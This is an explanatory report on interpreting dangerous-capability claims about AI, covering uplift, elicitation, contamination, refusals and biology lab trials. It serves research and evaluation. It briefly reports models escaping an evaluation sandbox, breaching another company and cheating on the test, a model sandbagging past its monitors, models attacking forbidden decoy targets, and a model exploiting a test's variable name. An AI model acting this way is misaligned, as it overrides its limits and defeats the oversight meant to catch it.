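# Output, autonomy, persistence and real-world effect in claims about dangerous AI capabilities

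## What a dangerous capability claim says, and the four questions it should answer

A dangerous capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a bank's computers or growing a pathogen. Much of the evidence for such claims comes from dangerous capability evaluations, which give a model a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, and record how well it does. Work on these evaluations increased in 2023. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sorts the abilities that testers look for into four domains: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, persuasion, and a system's ability to act and gather resources without people.

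The companies that build the models test them before release, and governments test them too. The UK founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. By the time its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out in December 2025, AISI had studied more than 30 of the most capable systems. It has also run joint tests with CAISI, its counterpart in the US government. Private firms such as the AI security company Irregular also publish assessments.

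Test results can delay a model's training or release. In what Karnofsky calls an if-then commitment, a developer promises that if a model reaches a capability threshold, it will delay the model until certain protections are in place. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such thresholds. The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm, and a model that reaches "Critical" also requires protections during development. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cyberattack, and models it was testing had recently broken into another company's systems. The company paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating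 in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, and at first limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

### The kinds of evidence

The evidence for a claim varies in how close it is to actual harm. Question sets, in which testers score a model's answers, are the furthest from it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one example, in which Google asked experts to judge whether its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A good score shows, at most, that a model has knowledge.

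Agent tasks, in which an AI agent has to get something done, come a step closer. An AI agent is a system that plans, uses tools and acts over many steps with little or no human oversight. In ExploitBench, one of the tests OpenAI ran on Astra, a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. While working on that set, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

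Simulated environments combine such tasks into a whole operation. The most common is the cyber range, a mock computer network where a multi-step attack can do no damage. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) warns that the institute's results come from "controlled tests, not real-world use". In controlled trials, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without an AI system and compare how they do.

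The last category is field incidents, in which someone outside any test was affected. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation had escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the models obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation.

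Evidence closer to harm has its own weaknesses. A question set is easy to repeat and gives every model the same test, whereas an incident happens once, with no comparison group, and the people behind it may hide it. AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that fraudsters often conceal their work and that reports do not always identify the model they used. Counting incidents does not solve these problems. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) uses the example of self-driving cars, where even an accurate crash count does not measure how safely a car can drive until someone has established how the count relates to that ability. For the same reason, a year without a known AI-assisted attack is weak evidence about what models can do.

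### The full form of a claim

A complete claim about a dangerous capability has seven terms: system S, with access A and human help H, did X in environment E, with a result lasting time T and effect Y compared with not having S. Few people state all seven, and headlines keep two or three, so readers fill in the rest with their own assumptions.

In an invented case, a tester reports that a model "can write dangerous phishing emails", which trick people into handing over a password or money. The table gives the full result behind the report and the misreading that each omission could cause.

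| Term | What happened in the invented test | What a reader may suppose if the term is missing |
|---|---|---|
| S, system | One version of a chat model, with web search | Any AI model can do it |
| A, access | A paid account, with the safeguards on | Only someone with special access could do it |
| H, human help | A person chose the targets and sent the emails | The model ran the fraud |
| X, what it did | Wrote emails after which 30 of 200 recipients typed in their passwords | It corrected the spelling, or it emptied accounts |
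| E, environment | A company's security exercise, with the spam filter off | The emails would get past a working filter |
| T, time | The passwords worked for two days | The intruder was in for good |
| Y, effect | The same person with a phishing kit bought online got 20 of 200 | All 30 were the model's doing |

If a claim leaves out A, a reader may think the result came from a specialist's laboratory when it came from an ordinary user account, and so worry too little, whereas leaving out Y makes the reader worry too much.

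Tests show how much access can matter. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) reports that language models generally gave minimal practical help with complex crime, but open-weight models (those anyone can download and modify) gave substantially more once someone had trained out their safeguards. Breaking a request into innocent-looking pieces also got more help than making an openly malicious request. Access includes the computing budget too, and AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changes its measured capability. OpenAI notes that its published cyber scores for Astra come from a restricted programme for defenders, not from the product ordinary customers get.

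The environment alone can determine whether a capability claim is true. OpenAI's experts tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and the model built working attack chains against both. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the capabilities Irregular observed did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. "Astra can break hardened systems" is therefore true or doubtful depending on which systems the speaker means and whose definition of "hardened" they are using.

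OpenAI's own statement of the Critical finding is better than most. OpenAI states that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security holes and turn them into attacks on a wide range of well-defended targets without human guidance. This supplies S, H, X and E, and partly supplies A. It leaves out how long an intruder would stay inside a target and what a skilled team could do with the tools it already has. The statement may be enough to trigger safeguards, but nobody could estimate damage from it.

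Others have drawn up similar requirements. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) would require a test report to state the threat scenarios, actors and contexts in scope, the boundaries of the system, and the link between measured performance and real consequences. CSIS lists six things that an evaluation should measure, including the actor and its existing resources, the bottleneck that the model removes, and the human work and physical constraints that remain. The list omits how long the result lasts, which is odd because duration helps distinguish a nuisance from an occupation.

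### Output, autonomy, persistence and real-world effect

Three of the seven terms (S, A and E) specify the test conditions. The other four answer the questions people usually mean when they ask whether a model is dangerous: what was produced, who did the work, whether it lasted, and what changed in the world.

Output is what the model produced in the test, such as an answer, a protocol, an attack program or a persuasive message. In the invented case, it is a set of emails. Evaluators can judge the emails by reading them or by counting the people they fool, and the results can differ because a fluent email may fool nobody.

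Autonomy is the share of the goal-setting, decisions and actions that the system handled without human help. Here the share was small, because the person wanted the passwords, picked the 200 targets, sent the messages and would have had to use whatever came back. If the model had done all of this after a single instruction, its emails might have been identical, but the claim would be different, because one criminal could then run a thousand such campaigns at once.

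Persistence is whether a result lasts, but the word has three senses that writers on the subject do not always distinguish. It can mean that a changed opinion endures, that an intruder keeps access to a network, or that an agent keeps itself running. Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. All three could occur in the phishing case. A recipient may go on believing that the email came from the bank until she telephones the bank. The stolen password works until the company resets it. An agent sending the emails might keep running after its operator had tried to stop it, say by copying itself to another machine.

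Real-world effect is a change in people, organisations or systems outside the test that would not have happened without the AI. The invented exercise had no such effect, because the employees' passwords went to their own security department. If a criminal used the same model to steal a pensioner's savings, the loss would be outside the test, but it would not be an effect of the model if he would have stolen them anyway with his old phishing kit. A claim of real-world effect therefore has to show both that the change happened outside the test and that it would not have happened without the AI, which is much harder to establish.

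### Uplift and the comparison with existing tools

Controlled trials approach that second half by measuring uplift: how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions. In one, people work alone with a search engine and other ordinary resources; in another, the AI system works alone; in the last, people work with the system. Their main measure is the ratio

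U = HAI / H,

where HAI is the performance of people with the AI system and H that of people without it. In the phishing case U is 30/20, or 1.5. They also define a synergy ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which sets the pair against the better of the two working separately (this S is a number and has nothing to do with the system S above). Suppose the model, left to choose targets and send emails by itself, got 24 passwords. Then S is 30/24, or 1.25, and the person was contributing something. Had it got 30 by itself, the person would have been little more than a courier. So a single trial can bear on autonomy as well as on uplift.

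When people cannot do the task at all unaided, H is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. But the ratio can mislead when H is small. A model that raises the number of victims from one to five adds four victims and scores U = 5, while one that raises it from 20 to 30 adds ten and scores only 1.5. A report should give the raw numbers beside the ratio.

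The claim should also state its uncertainty. If 30 of 200 people succeed with the model and 20 of 200 succeed without it, the difference is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.5 to 11.5. This trial would not establish whether the model helps. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, because they consider missing a dangerous model worse than a false alarm. They also think anyone reporting "no uplift" should have to show that the effect lies within limits set beforehand.

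The hardest choice is the baseline. Vaccaro and colleagues compare a model with open documents, search engines and commodity software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define marginal risk as the risk a model adds beyond existing technologies, including existing AI models. The two baselines can give very different results. If each model adds a little risk to the one before, no release will show a large increase over existing models, even if the series as a whole has added a lot. Keeping AI out of the comparison group is also hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that search engines now have AI built in and that participants in the "internet only" group may use a chatbot after hours. Where AI helps, both kinds of exposure will tend to make the measured uplift too small.

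Organizations also define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), researchers at RAND use it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK institute ties it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, has used it to mean improvement from one model version to the next.

### Capability, propensity and risk

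Dangerous capability claims concern what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition from philosophy, under which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". A single success may therefore be luck, and a failure may be the tester's fault. This makes elicitation important, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to draw out a model's best performance.

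Propensity is whether a model would do something harmful without being asked. A model that writes a phishing email on request shows capability, while an agent that is told to get an invoice paid by Friday and decides on its own to impersonate the finance director shows propensity. *PropensityBench* (2025) found that models' inclination towards harmful actions was largely unrelated to their position in a general ranking of ability. OpenAI's results also fit this pattern. When it set up decoy targets that a model was not supposed to touch, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for them in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. But later the same month, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the victim relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. A claim about propensity evidently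 needs to specify the environment just as much as a claim about capability does.

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. To estimate risk from the phishing result, one would have to know how many criminals would use the model, how many emails would get past a working filter, and how much the victims stood to lose. The test measures none of these. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) makes the same criticism of cyber testing in general, citing research effort spent on capabilities that never became practical threats.

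Karnofsky accepts the gap but draws a different lesson from it. If a model passed the hardest test that anyone could practically run, such as guiding an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a chemical weapon, it might still not raise the danger in the world. But there would be no practical way left to find out, so Karnofsky concludes that developers should act as though it probably did. This seems right as a rule for acting in ignorance, but a developer who adds safeguards after such a test is responding to a capability without having measured the risk.

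### Why the four questions do not form a scale

A model can matter a great deal with little or no autonomy, so it would be misleading to treat the four answers as a scale from output to real-world effect and rate a model by how far along it is. Under the High threshold for cyberattack in OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a model qualifies either by developing working attacks on well-defended systems or by meaningfully assisting people with complex intrusions. In biology, a correct protocol from a model could be dangerous in the hands of a trained virologist with a laboratory, even if the model did none of the lab work. The same protocol would help a novice with neither equipment nor practice much less.

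The importance of persistence varies just as much. A fraudster needs a password only for the few minutes a bank transfer takes, so resetting it the next day is too late to help. A spy who loses access after a few minutes has probably wasted his effort. A change of opinion that fades within a week usually matters little, but it could swing a close vote in the last days before an election.

Loss of control means that an AI system comes to operate outside anyone's control, and persistence is part of the definition of its worst case. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a classification by Stix and colleagues that rates events by how many people they affect and how badly, and by how difficult their consequences are to interrupt. An event low on both measures is a "deviation". An event that does severe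 damage is "bounded" loss of control if people can stop the damage, and "strict" loss of control if the damage is hard to stop.

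## What a test score shows about a model's output

Most evidence about a model's output reaches the public as a score, such as 58% on a virology test. Testers make a series of choices in producing that score, and a mistake in any of them can make it higher or lower than the model's true ability.

| Step | What makes the score too high | What makes the score too low |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | The tasks leave out the hard parts of the real job, or their answers were in the training data | The tasks need skills the real job does not, or have no solution |
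| Elicitation | Testers give hints that a real user would lack | Testers allow too few tools or too little time, or the model holds back |
| Attempts | The report gives the best of many tries as if it were one | The report gives one try when a real user could make many |
| Grading | The grader accepts shortcuts | The grader rejects sound answers |
| Safeguards | Refusals count as correct answers | Refusals count as wrong answers |

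A test score that is too high can make a model seem able to do something it can't, while one that is too low can hide an ability it has. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompting, further training or longer runs might bring out more. But OpenAI also suspects that one of Astra's most striking scores is too high.

### What the tasks measure

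Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, has a test called ABC-Bench in which AI agents design DNA fragments that can be joined into a viral sequence, redesign them to get past DNA suppliers' screening, and write code for a laboratory robot. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, every model beat the median PhD biologist on all three tasks. However, all three involved programming in Python, and the biologists fell behind most consistently on coding. They came closest to the models on evading screening, a task with no published recipe, which SecureBio suggests may be the more relevant one for biosecurity. A claim that AI beats biologists at assembling viral DNA would therefore rest partly on the models' skill at Python.

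OpenAI retired one of its biology tests because of a different validity problem. Models had to design DNA sequences that certain proteins would bind to, and the scoring relied on the predictions of another AI system, BPNet. Nobody had checked whether a better score meant better binding in a real cell, and OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell real skill from imitation of BPNet's mistakes.

Psychologists check validity by asking whether tests of one trait correlate more strongly with each other than with tests of other traits. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applied this check to 56 AI benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks often correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with each other. A model's safety score may therefore rise only because the model has become more capable.

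### Elicitation

Under-elicitation means that testers draw out less than a model can do. It exaggerated the new model's progress in one of the comparisons in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement that accompanied the model's release. On a set of 20 recent flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Astra scored 39.0% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol's score was artificially low because of the test's 300-turn limit, which customers using the model at full strength would not face. When Sol ran into fewer limits, it scored 11.5%, which makes Astra's score a little over three times as high instead of seven.

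A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra could sandbag without them catching it. Because of that pressure, the result is little evidence of how often Astra would sandbag unprompted. Still, a low score from a model that can sandbag undetected is weaker evidence that it lacks a capability than a low score from a model that can't.

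Testers can also give away too much. In another biology test that OpenAI has retired, the model had to identify which of five candidate protein designs worked, without being told how many did. Some versions of the model inferred that only one did, because a variable name in the test software included "single_true".

### Repeated attempts

If a model has probability p of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving the task at least once in k attempts is

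1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a task 20% of the time, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A tester could truthfully report either number.

The formula applies to a single task, and an average over many tasks usually rises more slowly with repeated attempts. In SRE-Bench, a model must work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts. The shortfall suggests that Sol could solve some tasks almost every time and others almost never. In the extreme case, a model that always solves 20 tasks in 100 and never solves the other 80 scores 20% however many attempts it gets.

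Whether to use the success rate for a single attempt or for several depends on whether the user can recognise a success. Someone attacking a computer usually knows at once whether the attack worked and can try again by using more computing, although each failure may alert the defender. A novice who gets ten different explanations for a failed cell culture may not know which is right, so the single-attempt figure is the better guide. Reports should give both figures. OpenAI does so for a test by Irregular, in which Astra solved nine of ten long attack tasks at least once and had an average success rate of 59%.

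Attempts also may not be independent. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* points out that if a model can improve at a task by trying it repeatedly, tests before release do not set an upper limit on what it can do.

### Contamination and the ExploitBench score

Contamination means the answers to a test, or something close to them, were in the model's training data. ExploitBench is vulnerable to contamination because its 41 V8 flaws are public. For each one, the model receives the flawed code, a short description and the patch that fixed it. Sol scored 78.5%, and Astra scored 100% even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

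OpenAI gives an example of how memory may have inflated the result. Astra received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different flaw, from 2024, and used it to run its own code on the target. This would endanger anyone with an old browser, but the recalled flaw would be of little use against an up-to-date browser, which has patches for both flaws.

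Astra scored 39.0% on the 20 newer flaws, which all became public between June and August 2026, after its knowledge cutoff. The 61-point difference between this score and its ExploitBench score isn't a reliable measure of contamination, because the two scores count different things. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends with the model running its own code. The score on the newer set is a success rate, and seems to be an average over attempts, since 39% of 20 flaws is not a whole number. If it is, Astra's best-of-five score on the newer set would be between 39%, if attempts on each flaw always or never succeeded, and 92%, if all flaws had the same odds (1 − 0.61^5). OpenAI also warns that some of the 20 flaws may not allow a full attack under the test's rules, so 100% may be out of reach.

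Contamination may account for most of the drop or only a little of it. Either way, the 39% figure is more useful, because it covers flaws that Astra could not have memorised.

### Grading and refusals

Graders can be too generous or too strict. ExploitGym, a larger test of the same skill, guards against shortcuts like the one with the 2024 flaw. The model has to retrieve a secret code from the target, and a second AI system then checks that the model used the intended flaw. Astra scored 42.4%, with no credit for partial progress. On SEC-Bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws, OpenAI found the public grader too strict. It could not reliably trace a flaw to its source, which limited scores, so OpenAI added an AI agent to audit each solution.

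Written answers in biology are harder to grade because there is no secret code to retrieve. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried an automated grader on laboratory instructions written by a language model and concluded that the grader's accuracy needed more rigorous study (*Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*).

Refusals can make an even larger difference. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the know-how people normally pick up by working in a lab. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.3%, which is below OpenAI's 80% threshold for concern. But it declined to answer 16 questions in full. OpenAI counts those as correct to get a conservative upper bound, which raises the score to 90%. SecureBio leaves refused questions out, which would give 38 of 44, or about 86%. Astra is below the threshold only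 if its refusals count as wrong answers.

Leaving refusals out of a score can also distort it, because the questions a model agrees to answer may well be the easier ones. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on questions about dangerous human pathogens in April 2026, two models scored higher, and one of them, Opus 4, had refused more than 90% of the questions. A refusal also doesn't always withhold the answer. GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and offered a harmless alternative, but its description of the alternative gave much of what the original task had asked for. For its most serious biology tests, OpenAI also runs a "helpful-only" version of the model, which largely avoids the problem of refusals.

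### Saturation and RAND's analysis

A test is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks. OpenAI has retired both automated tests it used to decide whether a model was High for cyberattack. A saturated score shows the model's minimum ability but not any progress beyond it. The effective maximum may be well below 100%, for instance if some official answers are wrong. OpenAI thinks that TroubleshootingBench, a test on unpublished laboratory protocols, may be close to saturation, although Astra scored only 48% on it, or 63% with refusals counted as correct.

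Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can show which questions still carry information. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) used it on eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 language models, estimating the difficulty of each question, how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and the ability of each model, all from the same table of right and wrong answers. In the common two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

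P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a its power to discriminate. Take two models with abilities 3 and 4, and set a to 1. On an easy question with b = 0 they succeed 95% and 98% of the time, and it would take hundreds of such questions to tell them apart. On a hard one with b = 3.5 they succeed 38% and 62% of the time.

In RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (August 2026), Ellison, Lee and colleagues used item response theory to study what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. They found that many tasks no longer provide information, while a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. Recent gains came mainly in difficult tasks that they describe as "theorized" to be relevant to real-world risks. This is a reason for more concern than an average score would suggest, because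 the average mixes those tasks with many that every recent model gets right. But item response theory uses only the pattern of answers, so it can establish that a question is hard for models, while evidence linking the question to an actual weapon has to come from elsewhere.

Saturated tests may still be useful. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* used an AI judge to compare records of how models had solved tasks, including only the tasks they had solved correctly. Predictions based on these comparisons had about a fifth of the error of predictions based on the saturated scores alone when estimating the models' ability on harder tasks. However, the method failed when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in early 2025 and judges from late 2024 underestimated them.

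### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in 2025. It is the best-known biology benchmark on which the top models can still improve. Each of its 322 questions describes a problem in a virology laboratory, sometimes with a picture, followed by four to ten statements. The model has to pick out every true statement and no false ones, so guessing rarely works. The questions cover methods that could be used for research or harm, but leave out openly hazardous material.

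Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported at the launch that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026 and beat all of them. Astra scored 57.8% in SecureBio's run, the highest score SecureBio had seen by September 2026. In OpenAI's own run, it scored 55.8%, or 63.1% with refusals counted as correct.

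These results support the claim that the best models answer written questions about virology problems better than virologists do, but they do not show that Astra is an expert at every kind of laboratory troubleshooting. On ProtocolQA Open-Ended, where models have to explain in their own words how to fix a faulty published protocol, Astra scored 41%, or 45% after the same adjustment. Both scores are below OpenAI's threshold of 54%, the score of a scientist at the 80th percentile. The VCT shows the model the correct statements, which may explain part of the difference between Astra's results on the two tests.

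### Whether benchmarks measure the right thing

Critics say that even a valid score on such tests does not measure what stops people from making weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the publicly described biology benchmarks had all saturated rapidly, including some designed to capture practical lab skills. It also found that the implications were still unclear, because benchmarks leave out many real-world complexities. The gap between benchmark results and an estimate of risk is also the main subject of Turner's (2026) review, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*.

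SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* defends benchmarks on cost and speed, while conceding many of their limits, including that the link between scores and potential harm is poorly understood. A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to build and a fraction of that to run on each new model, whereas a laboratory trial large enough to be informative costs millions and cannot be repeated for every release. Some evidence also suggests that benchmarks test a real bottleneck. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models in a 2025 laboratory trial often gave novices incorrect advice, so at least some of the trouble came from the models' output rather than the novices' lab technique.

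SecureBio also argues that benchmarks can rule abilities out. If testers have done everything they can to draw out a piece of knowledge and the model clearly lacks it, the model is unlikely to supply it to a criminal. OpenAI used this reasoning when it decided that Astra was not Critical in biology, because the model fell short of the pass mark on all four current tests of biological design. The inference depends on where the pass marks are set. OpenAI based three of them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and says that choosing the marks was difficult. The inference also depends on how fully the testers draw out the model's abilities. Sol's score on the newer V8 flaws doubled from 5.5% when it ran into fewer limits, so the original score would have been poor grounds for ruling anything out.

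## From a correct biology answer to a working laboratory result

To make anything in a biology laboratory, a person has to know the relevant facts, turn them into a workable plan, carry out the plan by hand, and end up with a product that functions. A model may help a great deal at one stage and very little at the next. In the simplest case, with only a plan and the work of carrying it out,

P(success) = P(sound plan) × P(lab work succeeds, given a sound plan).

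In a hypothetical example, AI raises the chance of having a sound plan from 20% to 60% for both an experienced scientist and a beginner. If the scientist can carry out a sound plan 80% of the time, their chance of success rises from 16% to 48%. If the beginner can do so 5% of the time, their chance rises from 1% to 3%. Both are three times as likely to succeed, but the beginner will still almost certainly fail.

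Researchers have studied the stages separately. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) tested mainly knowledge. AISI tested written plans, as did Anthropic in the 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) had novices work in a laboratory. The clearest case of a finished product is a set of AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria, described in *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026).

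| Stage | Study | Who did the work | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Correct answers to hard biology problems |
| Written plan | AISI | Non-experts | A plan with no essential part missing |
| Written plan | Anthropic | PhD-level biologists | A plan with few or none of 18 fatal errors |
| Laboratory work | Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Physical samples that passed laboratory checks |
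| Finished product | Igiogbe, on work at the Arc Institute | Professional researchers | New viruses that multiplied in bacteria |

### Written answers and plans

Zhang and colleagues gave their novices up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. People who could use several AI models got over 17% of the problems right, against about 5% for people with only the internet, so their accuracy was about three and a half times as high. The paper reports that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, which is one group's odds of success divided by the other's. A group that succeeds with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p).

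Novices gained a lot from AI on the Virology Capabilities Test. Those with AI scored 27.7%, against 5.1% for those without it, and outscored the average expert virologist. But novices using the models often did worse than the models did alone. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. The novices were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were completely confident in an answer, they were right about 45% of the time.

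The exception among the eight sets of tasks was a long exercise in designing a virology experiment, the closest of the eight to real laboratory planning. People without AI scored 58.2% on it and people with AI scored 53.4%, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect they made the exercise too easy for the group without AI by giving everyone the key scientific paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence for or against a benefit from AI.

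In AISI's study, non-experts who used AI to write a plan for recovering a virus, which means recreating it from its genetic material, had 4.7 times the internet group's odds of producing a feasible one (interval 2.8 to 7.9). This too is an odds ratio, so the difference in success rates depends on how well the internet group did. If 20% of that group wrote a feasible plan, then 54% of the AI group did, which is 2.7 times the rate. If 50% did, the AI group's rate is 82%, or about 1.6 times as high. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely", which would be about right only if hardly anyone in the internet group succeeded.

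Transformer also wrote that AISI had tested the capability in a real laboratory. AISI scored plans out of ten, with any score below five meaning that an essential component was missing, and then tried selected AI-written plans in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. This is good evidence that a high-scoring plan can work, but it doesn't show that the person who produced the plan could carry it out. AISI adds that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Uplift can't be calculated from this finding without a comparison group's success rate. The link between consulting the model and succeeding may also arise because keen participants both ask more questions and work more carefully.

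Anthropic found that AI significantly helped biologists write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, whereas RAND's 2024 red-team study had found no significant benefit from AI in planning an attack. Anthropic gave the biologists 16 hours, and graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. The twelve biologists who used Mythos Preview with its safeguards removed wrote significantly better plans than the six who had only the internet. The AI-assisted plans still contained 4.3 fatal errors on average, and the best had two, so none of the plans would have worked.

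Five plans that the model wrote without a biologist averaged 4.0 fatal errors, which suggests that the biologists added little. But the groups were small, and the results were uneven across models. Biologists using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 fatal errors, while an earlier group using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, though the earlier group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 would be a notable result. It also warned that even a perfect plan would leave a significant gap between the protocol and its execution, because the work is difficult for experts too.

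### The Active Site trial

Early attempts to measure that gap were tiny. In a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Romero-Severson and colleagues had ten novices try to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Those with AI seemed to do somewhat better, but with so few participants, only a very large difference could have been statistically significant.

The trial by Hong and colleagues was fifteen times as large. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, recruited 153 people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 to work with AI and the internet and 76 to work with the internet alone. They blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for the internet-only group.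 The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen out dangerous biology questions.

Between June and August 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using only harmless materials. The first task tested basic measuring skill. The three core tasks were growing human cells (cell culture), assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus, and the last was measuring a sample of genetic material. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study but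 had no authority over its design. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

Hong and colleagues chose completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the first rate to the second is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

AI looked more useful in some of the other results. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group (P = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). The latter difference is significant by the usual standard, but it is one of several comparisons, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for the extra chances of a false positive.

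After seeing the results, they also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI has a 1.42-fold effect on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (a loss of about a quarter) to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was 85.5%.

Finally, the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed each step except the last one in the cloning task, where the internet group did better. These results are weaker evidence than 21 separate comparisons would be, because the steps in a task come in sequence, and a person in the AI group who starts promptly and gets far raises that group's share at every step they complete. Even so, the pattern suggests that AI helped people to get started and to keep going.

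### What the trial could not detect

A result like 5.2% against 6.6% can easily turn into "AI doesn't help novices in the lab", and from there into an argument for releasing a model. Whether it supports that depends on the trial's power, which is its chance of finding an effect of a given size if the effect exists. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

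n = [1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

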